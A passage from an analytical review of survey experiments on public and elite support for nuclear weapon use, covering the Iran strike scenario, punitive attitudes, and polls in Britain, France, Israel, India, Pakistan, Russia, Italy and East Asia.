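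The researchers had also predicted a decoy effect, in which an inferior option makes the one next to it look better, in the group that started with the smaller strike. But adding the larger strike did little to increase support for the smaller one. Thirty-nine people switched from the ground war to the smaller strike, but 36 switched the other way and 45 switched from the smaller strike to the larger. Among people who had considered the larger strike first, offering the smaller one won over many who had refused.

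Many of the people who switched from the ground war to the smaller strike still objected to nuclear weapons. Of these 169 people, 49% said the feeling that nuclear weapons should *never* be used had been moderately or very important to them, and about 82% said the same of the feeling that killing 100,000 was "somehow better" than killing two million. They gave these ratings after choosing, so some may have been looking for a justification.

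### Punishing people who seem to deserve it

In 2019, Slovic and colleagues studied who approves of a nuclear strike. Sagan and Valentino had found that supporters of the death penalty were more willing to bomb Iran, and the new survey also covered three other domestic issues. Respondents scored a point each for favouring the death penalty for murder, backing a strict abortion ban, approving of immigration raids, and putting gun rights ahead of gun control. Overall, 34.2% approved of the nuclear strike, including fewer than 10% of those with no points and 66% of those with all four.

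None of these questions concerns Iran. Slovic and colleagues think they are linked by punitiveness, a general disposition to favour harsh punishment. They borrow the term "virtuous violence" from Alan Fiske and Tage Rai for harm that people inflict because they believe it is right. They acknowledge that opponents of abortion may reject the label "punitive", and report that leaving out the abortion question would not materially change their results.

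Political loyalty explains much of the pattern but not quite all. Intention to vote for Donald Trump in 2020 accounted for 22% of the variation in approval, and adding the four domestic questions raised this to 27%. Approval also varied with how close people felt to Iranians. Respondents picked a pair of circles to represent themselves and Iranians. Of those who chose circles with no overlap, 47% approved, compared with 7% and 12% of those who chose the two pairs with the most overlap.

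A companion survey asked 219 people about a missile strike instead of a nuclear attack. The strike would hit the Iranian base that had shot down an American plane and killed its pilot, and it could kill up to 150 Iranians. Only 36.5% favoured it, and the same domestic views predicted support. The target was military, so punitiveness seems to go with support for lethal retaliation in general, not only with willingness to target civilians.

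The 2024 survey used a longer list of eight questions. It added questions about whether Hell exists, for example, whether "some people deserve to suffer" and whether Confederate monuments should stay in public places.

| Punitive answers | Prefer the strike killing 100,000 (%) | Prefer the strike killing 2 million (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 10.5 | 8.0 |
| 2–4 | 34.7 | 28.0 |
| 5–8 | 47.2 | 42.7 |

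These answers also account for most of the gap between the parties. Overall, 43.5% of Republicans and 20.6% of Democrats chose the smaller strike, but among the most punitive respondents, 46.9% of Republicans and 46.7% of Democrats did. If Democrats had been as punitive as Republicans but kept their own rate of support at each level of punitiveness, about 42% would have chosen it. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* concludes that Republican hawkishness is better understood as psychological than as political.

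That conclusion goes too far, because a person's score partly measures which party they belong to. Gun rights, abortion and the southern border are among the issues that most divide the two parties. Only 2% of Republicans had a low score, and the comparison among high scorers includes only 45 Democrats. Still, people who chose the strike and people who chose the ground war differed on the questions most plainly about punishment. Of those who chose the smaller strike both times, 70% favoured the death penalty and 31% agreed that some people deserve to suffer, compared with 46% and 18% of those who chose the ground war both times. So punitiveness probably matters apart from party, but we can't tell from this survey how much of the party gap it explains.

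A wish to punish was usually not enough by itself either. When the story did not mention troop deaths, only 19% of the most punitive respondents chose the smaller strike, even though Iran had still attacked first. That share was 42% when 100 soldiers were at stake and 65% when 40,000 were. The threat to soldiers also raised support among the least punitive respondents, from 1% when troop deaths were not mentioned to 29% when 40,000 soldiers were at stake.

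### Morality on the side of the bomb

Many people consider it a moral duty to repay a wrong, respect authority and stand by their own group. *Greater Goods* (Rathbun and Stein, 2020) found that all three values were associated with greater support for nuclear use among the Americans it surveyed. Respondents weighed several values against each other rather than applying any one as an absolute rule. The paper argues that the debate over the nuclear taboo often mistakenly treats morality as a restraint on calculation.

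On this view, someone who picks the nuclear option because it works better may be acting from a sense of duty to protect fellow citizens. The experiment on terrorists with stolen nuclear technology could not have detected this motive, because a respondent who felt that duty would have made the same choice as one who cared only about military usefulness.

Pomeroy and Rathbun (2024) re-analysed Rathbun and Stein's survey in *Just business?* to examine why group-centred values go with support for using nuclear weapons against terrorists. They found that people who hold these values more strongly also condemn the enemy more strongly, and that this condemnation accounts for much of their greater support. This is a correlation, so people might equally condemn an enemy more harshly because they already favour attacking it.

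The same doubt applies to the 2015 finding that most supporters of the strike blamed Iranian civilians for not overthrowing their government. *What I don't know can hurt you* varied blame directly by asking people whether a pilot should fire on a building, killing an Islamic State operative and a bystander. People found the attack much more acceptable when the bystander was guilty than innocent, but whether the bystander was local or foreign made no significant difference. Blame can evidently cause support, but the experiment did not test whether it does so for an attack on a whole city, whose residents include children.

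Most supporters of the strike on Mashhad cared whether their choice was moral. About 60% of those who chose the smaller strike both times said it was important to them that their decision was "justified and virtuous", compared with 72% of those who chose the ground war both times.

### Women and soldiers' lives

Sagan had attributed women's unexpected support for bombing Iran to their protectiveness towards American troops. The 2024 survey tested that explanation by comparing responses to stories that gave a figure for troop deaths with responses to those that didn't.

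When the story included a figure, 39% of women and 28% of men chose a nuclear strike, compared with 13% of women and 16% of men when it did not. The men's small lead without a figure could easily be chance, so the article's claim that the difference between the sexes reversed is too strong. But the women's lead did disappear, and that change is far too large to be chance. This supports Sagan's account well, although the versions without a figure ran on a later date.

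In 2019, Slovic and colleagues used the original story, with 20,000 soldiers at stake, and found that 38% of men and 30% of women approved of the strike. They asked about approval rather than preference, and the gap is just within the margin of error. Still, if women had a strong and general tendency to favour the strike when soldiers are in danger, it should have shown up in these results.

### Reasons in respondents' own words

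Respondents then wrote a short paragraph explaining their second choice. *To 'use or not to use' nuclear weapons?* (Karlsson-Larsson, Slovic and colleagues, 2025) sorted 2,422 of these answers with a statistical method that finds words that tend to occur together. The method produced ten patterns of reasoning, and the researchers read typical examples before naming them. Most answers mixed several patterns, so the table places each person under the most prominent one. It leaves out two rare patterns that covered 44 people.

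| Main line of reasoning | People | Chose either nuclear strike (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear attack invites others | 553 | 1 |
| It is wrong to kill innocent people | 550 | 6 |
| American lives are worth more | 332 | 94 |
| A difficult choice between bad options | 244 | 71 |
| Humanitarian rights and ethics | 207 | 11 |
| It is time for payback | 198 | 82 |
| A quick end is worth it | 186 | 46 |
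| Fewer deaths in total | 108 | 63 |

Among those who chose a strike, about 35% wrote mainly that American lives are worth more, and about 18% wrote mainly about payback. But of the 112 people who chose to kill two million when a strike killing 100,000 would have saved just as many soldiers, nearly half wrote mainly about payback. Punishment seems to drive the most extreme choices, though most people who supported a strike said their main reason was something else.

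Among those who chose the ground war, about 46% wrote mainly about innocent people or humanitarian principles, and about 35% feared that a nuclear attack would lead to others. Press, Sagan and Valentino found a similar fear of precedent in 2013. Moral objections look more common here than in that experiment, perhaps because the target was a city, Mashhad, rather than terrorists.

People giving written reasons may leave out motives they are ashamed of, and someone who wants revenge can easily write about saving troops instead. The figure for revenge is therefore best read as a minimum.

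### Why the later figures are lower

Sagan and Valentino's 2015 survey is famous for finding majority support, whereas most of the figures in later surveys are well below half. Part of the contrast arises because the 2024 average of 31.6% for the smaller strike includes groups with few or no soldiers at stake. With 20,000 soldiers at stake, as in 2015, 46% preferred the smaller strike in 2024, down from 56%, and 36% preferred the larger one, down from 48%. Among Republicans, 59% still preferred the smaller strike. Approval fell more steeply than preference, from 59% in 2015 to 34% in 2019.

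Differences between the samples could explain why approval was lower in 2019 than in 2015, but age can't account for the whole gap. The 2019 respondents came from Prolific instead of YouGov and were fairly young, and older people are more likely to support the strike. Yet approval was only 40% even in the oldest third of the 2019 sample. Among older, white, conservative Republican men, it was 58%, the same as for the whole country in 2015. If the choice of panel explains the difference, the panels must differ in traits other than age, race, sex, ideology and party.

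The answer scale changed too. In 2015, respondents marked one of six points, and only the two end points had labels. In 2019 every point had a label, so a person choosing the fourth had to say that they "slightly approve" of the nuclear strike. Slovic and colleagues tried both scales in other surveys that year and found more approval with the unlabelled one. Some of the original majority may therefore have marked a point near the middle without quite meaning to endorse the attack.

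The third possible explanation is when the surveys were taken. Barack Obama was president in 2015 and Trump in 2019. The story named no president, but Democrats may have been less willing to approve of an order they imagined Trump giving, and their approval was lower in 2019 than in 2015. The 2024 survey, taken under Joe Biden, fits this explanation. The 2019 results imply that no more than about 17% of Democrats approved of the strike. In 2024, with the same number of soldiers at stake, an average of 28% of Democrats preferred the strike across the two death tolls. More than half of Republicans favored it in both years. However, the 2019 survey measured approval while the 2024 survey measured preference, and relations with Iran had changed between the two.

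The panel, the scale and the president all changed between 2015 and 2019, and only the effect of the scale has been tested separately. These surveys therefore can't show whether Americans became less willing to bomb Iranian civilians. Putting the exact 2015 questions to both panels in the same week would show how much the panel matters, but it would not recover what people thought about Iran or their own president in July 2015.

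## Attitudes in other countries

Americans may be unusually willing to use force. Isernia and Everts studied the 2003 invasion of Iraq and found a "transatlantic gap" in opinion, according to Battistelli and Farruggia's summary. Europeans shared most American political values but saw war as a last resort. If that gap extends to nuclear weapons, the Iran survey is a poor guide to the nuclear taboo outside the United States.

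### Four nuclear-armed democracies

For *Kettles of Hawks* (2022), Sagan and Valentino worked with Janina Dill of the University of Oxford to survey citizens of the United States, Britain, France and Israel. All four countries have nuclear weapons, though Israel does not officially admit it.

In the news story, a terrorist group based in Libya is preparing a chemical attack on Washington, London, Paris or Tel Aviv, depending on the reader's country. The attack would kill about 3,000 people. A conventional air strike has a 45% chance of destroying the terrorists' laboratory, and a nuclear strike has a 90% chance. In the basic version, either strike would cause 2,700 casualties in Libya. If the terrorists go ahead whenever the strike fails, the average number of deaths at home is

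$$\text{conventional: }0.55\times 3{,}000=1{,}650\qquad\text{nuclear: }0.10\times 3{,}000=300$$

With odds like these, a majority or near majority in each country was willing to use nuclear weapons. Israelis were the most willing, followed by the French and Americans at about the same level, and then the British. The order was the same for willingness to target civilians deliberately.

Dill and colleagues conclude that American attitudes are not exceptional, and on this evidence they are right. They also argue that absolute prohibitions do little to shape opinion in any of the four countries. That is harder to accept, because choosing the conventional strike means 1,350 more deaths at home, on average, and saves nobody in Libya. If close to half the people in a country still chose it, many of them must have a considerable aversion to nuclear weapons, unless they doubted the odds or expected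 the nuclear strike to do more harm than they were told.

Support declined in all four countries as the number of civilian deaths in Libya rose. In the Iran survey, by contrast, approval was the same at 100,000 deaths as at two million. One possible reason is that the Libya story gives a death toll for both strikes, so readers can compare the nuclear strike with the other. Another is that its tolls are in the thousands, and people may still be able to picture differences at that scale.

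Support may be higher in Israel partly because the country has fewer people, so the same 3,000 deaths would be about 35 times as large a share of its population as of America's. Within each country, people who valued their compatriots' lives well above foreigners' were more willing to use nuclear weapons, as were those who believed in retribution. ELAC (2022), the Oxford institute that Dill co-directs, describes a related study of Americans, Britons and Israelis that did not involve nuclear weapons. In that study, nationalism and views on whether soldiers had consented to take risks helped explain how people would divide danger between their own soldiers and foreign civilians.

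Pelopidas and Egeland (2023), whose objection Battistelli and Farruggia report, point out that these results conflict with ordinary polls, several of which found fairly strong opposition to nuclear use in France, Britain and the United States. The Iran survey conflicts with American polls on first use in a similar way, so both kinds of result may be accurate. Tannenwald objected to the choice of targets in her 2021 reply to this line of research, titled "Public Support for Using Nuclear Weapons on Muslims". The best-known scenarios are set in Iran, Syria and Libya, and none has a version with a different kind of enemy, so they can't separate a general willingness to use nuclear weapons from hostility towards Muslims.

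### India and Pakistan

For *When Foreign Countries Push the Button*, Schwartz (2024) surveyed more than 650 Indians in 2021, using a similar story about terrorism. In the story, a nuclear strike destroys an underground Islamic State laboratory for atomic weapons, unintentionally killing 1,000 civilians and injuring 1,200. Each respondent read that India, the United States or Pakistan had carried out the strike.

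Among Indian respondents, 55.7% approved of an Indian strike, close to the 53.8% of Americans who approved of an American one in the same story. But only about 220 Indians read each version, so the margin of error is nearly 7 points and true support could be just below half. The respondents came from an online panel that matched the Indian population on age and came fairly close on party support, but was skewed on some other traits. The story also describes a strike that has already succeeded, so people who approved did not have to accept any risk of failure, and some of their approval may be for the outcome, as with Hiroshima.

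Indians were as willing to approve of an American strike (54.5%) as of their own, but significantly less willing to approve of a Pakistani one. Schwartz had registered the opposite prediction about friendly countries before collecting his data. Tannenwald thinks the taboo works partly because American officials have long feared that a nuclear strike would alienate their friends abroad. This result suggests that the fear may be exaggerated for a small strike on terrorists, though it could still be justified for an attack on a city.

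Neither this story nor the Libyan one involves an enemy that could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Koch and Wells, who had studied vivid descriptions of nuclear damage in the United States, worked with Kristyn Karl on *Testing the Firebreak* (2026), which covers a case where both sides have nuclear weapons. A "firebreak" is the barrier that is supposed to keep a conventional war from becoming nuclear. The study reports interviews from early 2023 with 2,000 Pakistanis, at home, and 4,155 Indians, by telephone.

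In the survey's scenario, the neighbouring country attacks a military base in Kashmir, a territory that India and Pakistan both claim, and the respondent's army fights back. The neighbour then bombs a base in the respondent's homeland with either conventional weapons or a low-yield nuclear weapon, a comparatively small one meant for the battlefield. Respondents chose how their country should reply. The conventional and low-yield nuclear replies would kill the same number of people, and the high-yield nuclear reply would kill several times as many.

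| Respondents and the attack on their homeland | Conventional reply (%) | Low-yield nuclear reply (%) | High-yield nuclear reply (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indians, after either kind of attack | About 30 | About 40 | 28–32 |
| Pakistanis, after a conventional attack | 51 | 38 | 12 |
| Pakistanis, after a nuclear attack | 24 | 45 | 31 |

About 70% of Indians and about half of Pakistanis would have used nuclear weapons first, although the Indian government's declared policy is never to do so. Pakistanis were much more willing to use nuclear weapons if India had used them first, whereas who went first made little difference to Indians.

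This is an exception to the pattern in other countries, where support falls if the enemy has nuclear weapons. It is partly explained by the survey question, which made respondents choose a strike and did not let them negotiate or hold fire. Carpenter and Montgomery raised the same objection to the Iran survey. People who wanted no strike at all may have chosen conventional bombs or picked almost at random. Hostility also contributed. 53% of Indians and 42% of Pakistanis said they felt far more warmly towards their own people than towards the neighbouring one. Without a description of what the weapons do, these respondents were 10 or 11 percentage points more likely than others to choose the high-yield strike. Among respondents who first read about fireballs and radiation, that difference disappeared.

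All the strikes hit military targets in thinly populated areas, and some respondents chose the low-yield weapon for reasons close to noncombatant immunity. One Pakistani respondent wanted revenge on the Indian army, "not the general public". Choosing the high-yield weapon is harder to reconcile with any concern for the dead, because respondents could have chosen a nuclear response that killed far fewer people.

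Other surveys also find the Indian public permissive about nuclear use. An earlier experiment by Valentino and Sagan, cited by Koch, Karl and Wells, found just over half of Indians willing to use nuclear weapons against terrorists based in Pakistan. *Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy* (Sukin, Rodriguez and Herzog, 2026) reports a June 2023 survey of 27,250 people in 24 countries. Most respondents in every country except India and Nigeria disagreed that using nuclear weapons could ever be morally justified. The evidence for Pakistan is more mixed. In an ordinary poll in 2019, taken soon after India and Pakistan had bombed each other's territory, most Pakistanis opposed first use against India.

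### Russia before and after the invasion of Ukraine

Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, has argued that Russia's leaders will not use nuclear weapons because they would lose the support of Russian society. Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco have tested whether Russians would object.

In 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Smetana and Onderco ran the first experiment reported in *From Moscow With a Mushroom Cloud* (2023). A representative sample of Russians read a scenario in which Russia was losing a war with NATO in the Baltic states and Moscow was considering a limited strike to shock NATO into stopping. Respondents were significantly more averse to a nuclear strike than to a conventional one, and 28% agreed with nuclear use.

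In June 2024 they asked again, with the help of the Levada Center, an independent Russian polling organisation. Smetana and Onderco (2024), in *What the Russian Public Thinks About the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, report results from 1,600 people in 50 regions:

- 29% agreed with a nuclear strike on a NATO base in Poland, even though Russia would otherwise lose a war in the Baltics.
- 28% agreed with a nuclear strike on a military target in Ukraine, where the alternative was losing Crimea.
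- 36% agreed with a nuclear explosion over the Black Sea as a demonstration.

The journal version appeared in 2025. Peace Research Center Prague's notice of its publication, *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too*, describes the main finding as stability despite the war and the accompanying nuclear threats. The two figures for a strike on NATO are close, but how much change they rule out depends on how many people read each version. If about 500 people read about a nuclear strike on NATO each time, the margin of error on the difference would be between 5 and 6 points. The experiments are good evidence against a large swing towards nuclear use, but they may not have detected a modest rise or fall.

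Smetana and Onderco also compare Russians' willingness to strike Poland and Ukraine. Russians were no more willing to strike Ukraine, even though no nuclear ally has promised to defend it. This suggests that fear of retaliation is not the only reason for their reluctance. The evidence is not decisive, because Western governments had warned that NATO would respond forcefully to nuclear use in Ukraine, and Russians might also worry about fallout from a neighboring country.

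Levada's ordinary polls on whether Russian nuclear use in the Ukraine conflict could be justified seem to contradict the finding of stability. Free Russia Forum's *Nearly 40% of Russians approved of a nuclear strike on Ukraine* (2024) gives the trend.

| Levada poll | Could be justified (%) | Could not be justified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 29 | 56 |
| July 2024 | 34 | 52 |
| November 2024 | 39 | 45 |

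If Levada surveyed its usual 1,600 or so people each time, a 10-point rise is about three times its margin of error. Alexei Levinson, a senior researcher at Levada, called the result alarming and blamed the leadership's frightening talk about nuclear weapons.

The two sets of results can both be right. The experiments compare 2021 with June 2024, whereas the polls begin in 2023 and half of the rise came after the second experiment. The questions also differ. Saying that a strike could be justified is a weaker commitment than agreeing with a particular strike, and in November 2024 only 11% chose "definitely". These respondents were also not all eager for a wider war. *Majority of Russians Favor Talks to End Ukraine War*, published by Russia Matters, reports that the poll in which a third of Russians called nuclear use justified also found record support for peace talks. Still, "stable" describes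 Russian opinion only up to the middle of 2024. Smetana and Onderco call Russians' belief in the nuclear taboo "rather firm", which fits badly with Levada's results five months later.

### Answers given under an authoritarian government

Russians have reason to be careful about what they tell a stranger who asks about the war, and Levada usually interviews people face to face. CEPA, an American research organisation, writes that Levada's own evidence does not support the widespread Western belief that fear shapes the answers. However, as a polling organisation, Levada has an obvious interest in people trusting its results.

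In the experiments, respondents judged a strike that their own government had decided on or was considering, so anyone frightened would have been likely to agree with it. About 70% disagreed, so if fear distorted the results, real support was probably even lower than 28 or 29%. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs report *Most Russians Oppose Using Nuclear Weapons in Ukraine* found similar opposition during the war, with 69% saying that using a tactical nuclear weapon there would never be justified.

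Fear of answering honestly is a bigger problem for measuring the trend, because repression in Russia has increased since 2022. If private support had fallen by 5 points between the two experiments while another 5% of the population became too nervous to disagree, the published figure would not have moved. Some of the later rise in Levada's polls could also reflect growing caution, or people repeating what they hear on television, where commentators talk about nuclear strikes far more freely than officials do. People who distrust the government may refuse to be interviewed, which would make the sample look more loyal than the country.

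The comparison between nuclear and conventional strikes is more reliable. Both groups should be equally nervous, so fear alone can't easily explain why Russians accept one weapon more than the other.

Chinese respondents probably feel pressure to say they oppose first use, because their government's declared policy is never to use nuclear weapons first. Summaries of the Chinese research disagree. Schwartz, in Lawfare, lists China among the countries where experiments find a majority or near majority in favour when nuclear use has a clear benefit. Horschig, in *Israel and the Nuclear Norm*, writes that Chinese citizens strongly oppose nuclear use under any circumstances. Differences in the questions might explain the disagreement, as they do in the United States, but neither summary reliably shows what most Chinese people think.

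### Countries under American nuclear protection

Most respondents to surveys about nuclear use live in countries that have nuclear weapons. American allies such as Italy, Japan and South Korea rely instead on a US promise to defend them, with nuclear weapons if necessary.

In January 2025, Battistelli and Farruggia asked 802 Italians to choose between two statements. Of these, 81% agreed that nuclear weapons are fundamentally different from conventional ones and always wrong to use, 10% agreed that they are merely more powerful and sometimes appropriate, and 9% gave no answer. Each statement combines two ideas, so neither fits the view of someone who thinks nuclear weapons are fundamentally different but might be needed one day. The question also mentions no war, no enemy and no loss that Italy might suffer by not using nuclear weapons.

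The reasons people gave are more informative than the headline figure. Battistelli and Farruggia asked the 81% why nuclear use is always wrong.

| Main reason | Share of those who call nuclear use always wrong (%) |
|---|---|
| Harm to civilians | 51 |
| Possible nuclear retaliation | 15 |
| Immoral in itself | 12 |
| Setting a precedent | 8 |
| Harm to the environment | 8 |
| Illegal | 6 |

Four in five Italians said "always", but only 18% of them, or about 15% of all Italians, gave the reason that nuclear use is immoral or illegal, which does not depend on a particular strike's effects. The largest group objected to the killing of civilians, and some of its members might think differently about a small weapon used on a remote base.

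Italians who favoured the death penalty and would take up a weapon against a criminal themselves were more willing to accept nuclear use. Once Battistelli and Farruggia controlled for these attitudes, political orientation no longer made a significant difference. Punitive attitudes thus seem to matter in Italy much as they do in the United States. But younger Italians were more open to nuclear use than older ones, whereas in the Iran survey older Americans were more likely to support the strike.

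Elsewhere in Europe, the war in Ukraine appears to have changed some minds. Horschig cites a survey from March 2022, just after the invasion, in which 85% of Central and Eastern Europeans said that no situation could morally justify using nuclear weapons. But Onderco, Smetana and Etienne, in *Hawks in the making* (2023), surveyed one group of Europeans in September 2020 and again in June 2022, and found them more willing to use nuclear weapons the second time. Because the same people answered both times, the change cannot be due to the second sample containing more hawks. It is odd that the invasion seems to have changed Europeans' views but had little detectable effect on Russians', though the Europeans had a new threat to worry about.

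There is less evidence from East Asia. Schwartz cites an experiment by Lauren Sukin in which most South Koreans opposed using nuclear weapons first in a conflict with North Korea, even after the North had threatened to use its own. Such a war would be fought on their own peninsula, so they have practical as well as moral reasons to object. In the survey of 24 countries by Sukin and colleagues, 50% of South Koreans and 57% of Japanese strongly disagreed that nuclear use could be moral, compared with 45% of all respondents. Japan's figure was above average, as one might expect of the only country to have suffered nuclear attack, but lower than Italy's (62%) and Germany's (61%). The survey asked about nuclear use in general, so it does not show how Japanese people would respond if a missile were about to hit Tokyo.

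### Which figures can be compared

The next table lists the national results that include a scenario or a clear percentage. Its last column shows which figures are comparable because they come from the same or nearly the same question.

| Country and year | Scenario | Civilian deaths stated | In support (%) | Comparable with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, France, United States, Britain (published 2022) | Strike on a terrorist chemical laboratory in Libya | 2,700 casualties in the basic version | Majority or near majority | One another |
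| India, 2021 | Completed strike on a terrorist atomic laboratory | 1,000 | 55.7 approve | United States, 2021 (53.8) |
| India, 2023 | First use after a conventional attack by Pakistan | Same as a conventional reply, or several times more | About 70 choose it | Pakistan, 2023 |
| Pakistan, 2023 | First use after a conventional attack by India | Same as a conventional reply, or several times more | About 50 choose it | India, 2023 |
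| Russia, 2021 | Strike on NATO to avoid defeat in the Baltics | Not given | 28 agree | Russia, 2024, strike on NATO |
| Russia, 2024 | Strike on a NATO base to avoid defeat in the Baltics | Not given | 29 agree | Russia, 2021 |
| Russia, 2024 | Strike on a military target in Ukraine | Not given | 28 agree | Russia, 2024, strike on NATO |
| Russia, November 2024 | Nuclear use in the Ukraine conflict, in general | None | 39 call it justified | Levada's polls of 2023 and July 2024 |
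| Italy, 2025 | Nuclear use in general | None | 10 call it sometimes appropriate | No other row |

The percentages for different countries are not directly comparable because the surveys asked different questions. India's figure is about seven times Italy's, but Indians had to choose a weapon after reading a scenario in which a neighbour had bombed their country, while Italians chose between two general statements. The Indian and Pakistani surveys are more alike, but one was conducted by telephone and the other in person, where Pakistanis might have felt some pressure to sound patriotic.

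Majorities in some countries outside the United States would therefore also approve of nuclear strikes in some situations. This is clearest in India, and in Israel when a nuclear weapon works much better than a conventional one. Approval in France is close to the American level, while approval in Britain is lower. No nuclear option had majority support in Russia, and South Koreans mostly rejected first use.

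Most of these strikes, however, target laboratories and military bases, whereas the strike in the Iran survey targeted a city's population. Outside the United States, only the work of Dill and colleagues in Britain, France and Israel offers a comparable test of willingness to kill civilians on purpose. An Indian's approval of a strike on a terrorist laboratory, or a Russian's rejection of one on a Polish base, does not show whether either would support destroying Mashhad.

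## Whether leaders follow public opinion on nuclear use

In the United States, only the president can order a nuclear strike, and the order does not need the agreement of Congress or the military. Public attitudes therefore matter only if they affect what a president decides or what other governments expect a president to decide.

### Permission, restraint and threats

Horschig argues that leaders may be more inclined to use a nuclear weapon if they believe the public supports them, even if public opinion has little effect on nuclear policy in general. Such support would make a difference only to a president who had some wish to strike. Because the president would act first and the public would react, approval of a strike is a more relevant measure than preference for one. In the Iran and North Korea surveys, more respondents approved of the nuclear strikes than preferred them.

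Public opposition might restrain a president who wants to strike, as Dulles thought world opinion did in 1953. Presidents may also worry about how later generations will judge them. They would have to guess at that judgment, because public opinion can change greatly, as American opinion of Hiroshima has.

Public opinion could matter even if nobody fires a nuclear weapon. A nuclear threat works only if its target thinks the other side might carry it out, and opinion could make that easier or harder to believe. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, explain why nuclear threats are hard to believe. Striking a nuclear-armed enemy invites nuclear retaliation, and striking a weaker one could bring sanctions and a loss of standing. Threats made on behalf of an ally are even harder to believe. The French president Charles de Gaulle doubted that the United States would "trade New York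 for Paris", and an enemy who thinks American voters would never accept such a trade has another reason to doubt the threat. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Hesitant to Use Nuclear Weapons to Defend Allies* makes this point about NATO, which relies heavily on American nuclear forces. If the American public stays firmly and vocally opposed to using those forces for allies, their power to deter is "muddled".

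Voters can also make a threat harder to abandon. A leader who publicly threatens an enemy and then backs down may lose support at home for being inconsistent, a loss political scientists call audience costs. The enemy knows this, so it may take the threat more seriously.

A hawkish public might prevent a war by making the president's threats believable, but if the threats failed, it might also make a nuclear strike more likely.

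### Officers, legislators and citizens

If most of the public would go along with a strike, restraint may depend on elites, meaning legislators, officials and security professionals. In *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, Logan (2025) ran parallel survey experiments on three American samples: the general public before the war in Ukraine, the general public after it began, and military officers and strategists after it began. The later public sample is the fairest comparison for the officers and strategists because both groups answered while Russia's nuclear threats were in the news.

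The public was willing to support nuclear use, while the officers and strategists were significantly more reluctant. Logan attributes this difference to most citizens paying little attention to nuclear weapons and knowing little about them. Smeltz, Kafura and Weiner report in *Majority in US Want to Learn More about Nuclear Policy* that Americans credit the nuclear arsenal with deterring attacks, but are less sure how it affects their country or their own safety.

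If attention and knowledge explain the gap, citizens who have more of either should answer more like the officers. Logan found that they did, and were less likely than other citizens to support nuclear use. This is good evidence for the explanation, but Logan did not assign knowledge at random. People who already dread nuclear weapons have more reason to read about them, so their aversion may have come before their knowledge. Koch and Wells did assign information at random, and their descriptions of nuclear damage reduced support, so that kind of knowledge probably explains part of the gap. Their result does not show whether an officer's knowledge of targets and launch procedures has the same effect.

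Elites and citizens also differ outside the American armed forces. In *Elite-public gaps in support for nuclear and chemical strikes*, Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf (2024) surveyed British parliamentarians and citizens and found that the two groups differed substantially in their support for both kinds of strike.

In Germany, politicians and the public have more in common. The country hosts American nuclear bombs, which German aircraft would carry in a war. In *German views on US nuclear weapons in Europe*, Onderco and Smetana (2021) surveyed 2,020 citizens and 101 members of the national parliament, the Bundestag. They found doubts about the bombs' military usefulness and an aversion to using them, and many politicians and citizens wanted them removed. But with only 101 legislators, the margin of error on a comparison between the two groups is about 10 percentage points when opinion is evenly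 split, so the survey could miss a moderate gap.

Two groups can differ in how much they support a nuclear strike and still react the same way to new information. For example, a higher civilian death toll might lower support from 50% to 40% among citizens and from 20% to 10% among officers, a drop of 10 points in both groups. Schwartz and Horowitz cite political scientist Joshua Kertzer's review of 162 paired experiments, in which elites mostly reacted much as the public did, although gaps on nuclear questions are larger. If Kertzer is right, we can learn something about how elites would react from the many experiments on ordinary citizens, even where those experiments are a poor guide to how many elites would support a strike.

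Public ignorance and inattention do not always lead to differences between leaders' and citizens' views. Peace Research Center Prague's *Experimental research finds no elite-public gap in how human rights are weighed* describes four experiments on arms exports, run by Tobias Risse and Christoph Valentin Steinert with citizens and parliamentarians in Britain and Germany. The two groups did not detectably differ in how they weighed human rights against the benefits of a sale. Few voters follow arms exports closely, so Logan's account might have led one to expect a difference. Perhaps ignorance matters more with nuclear weapons because their effects are less familiar. Most people can grasp what a repressive government might do with rifles, but someone who has never read about radiation sickness may think of a nuclear weapon as just a bigger bomb.

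An officer who is reluctant to support a nuclear strike may still carry it out. Most of the active-duty troops polled in June 2025 said they would obey an order to drop a nuclear bomb on a city.

### Telling officials what the public wants

In *Atomic Responsiveness*, Smetana, Sukin and colleagues (2025) tested whether elites would change their minds if they learned that the public wanted a nuclear strike. They surveyed sitting members of the British Parliament, along with British and American government employees in policy roles, and varied how much public support for nuclear strikes the participants read about. Each participant considered three crises. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use* gives the results.

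| Crisis | What participants judged | Effect of strong public support |
|---|---|---|
| Iran has carried out a chemical attack | First use by their own country | More likely to endorse a strike, and to believe that their country would launch one |
| North Korea has carried out a nuclear strike | Nuclear retaliation by their own country | More support among British officials; no statistically significant effect among American officials or British parliamentarians |
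| India and Pakistan are in a nuclear conflict | How credible India's nuclear threats are | More credible in all groups |

The effect on first use is the most important result, and the Center describes it as clear and consistent. Fear of losing an election could explain why members of parliament follow the voters, but not why civil servants do. Officials may think a democratic government ought to do what the public wants. They may also take public approval as a sign that a strike is less outrageous than they had supposed. Officials moved by a sense of democratic duty would need to hear what their own country's voters think, while those who take approval as a sign that a strike is acceptable might be swayed by almost any evidence that respectable people accept nuclear use.

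Smetana and colleagues conclude that public opinion can both enable and constrain nuclear use. Separating these effects requires a control group of officials who read nothing about public opinion. Suppose that 35% of officials endorse a strike after reading that the public supports it, and 20% do after reading that the public opposes it. If 20% of the control group also endorses it, public support increased endorsement and opposition had no effect. If 35% of the control group does, opposition reduced endorsement and support had no effect. The gap between the first two groups is 15 points in both cases, but a peace movement could restrain officials only in the second.

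### Why opinion counted for less in retaliation

Lauren Sukin, one of the researchers, interprets the North Korean result in an interview with her university department, Oxford DPIR (*Lauren Sukin publishes new article exploring who really shapes nuclear decision-making*). She suggests that once someone has broken the nuclear taboo, strategy and military doctrine may take over, and the public can no longer act as a constraint.

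That may be correct, but the two crises differ in more than who used nuclear weapons first. North Korea can launch more nuclear weapons, while Iran has none in this scenario. An official deciding how to answer North Korea might ignore the polls because London or Los Angeles could be destroyed within hours. A version in which North Korea attacked with chemical weapons would help distinguish the two explanations.

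There may also have been fewer officials left to persuade about retaliation. According to YouGov's *The nuclear dilemma*, 6% of Britons think it would be acceptable for their country to use nuclear weapons first, but 55% would support a nuclear counterattack. If officials' views differ in a similar way, more of them would already favour retaliation before learning that the public supports it.

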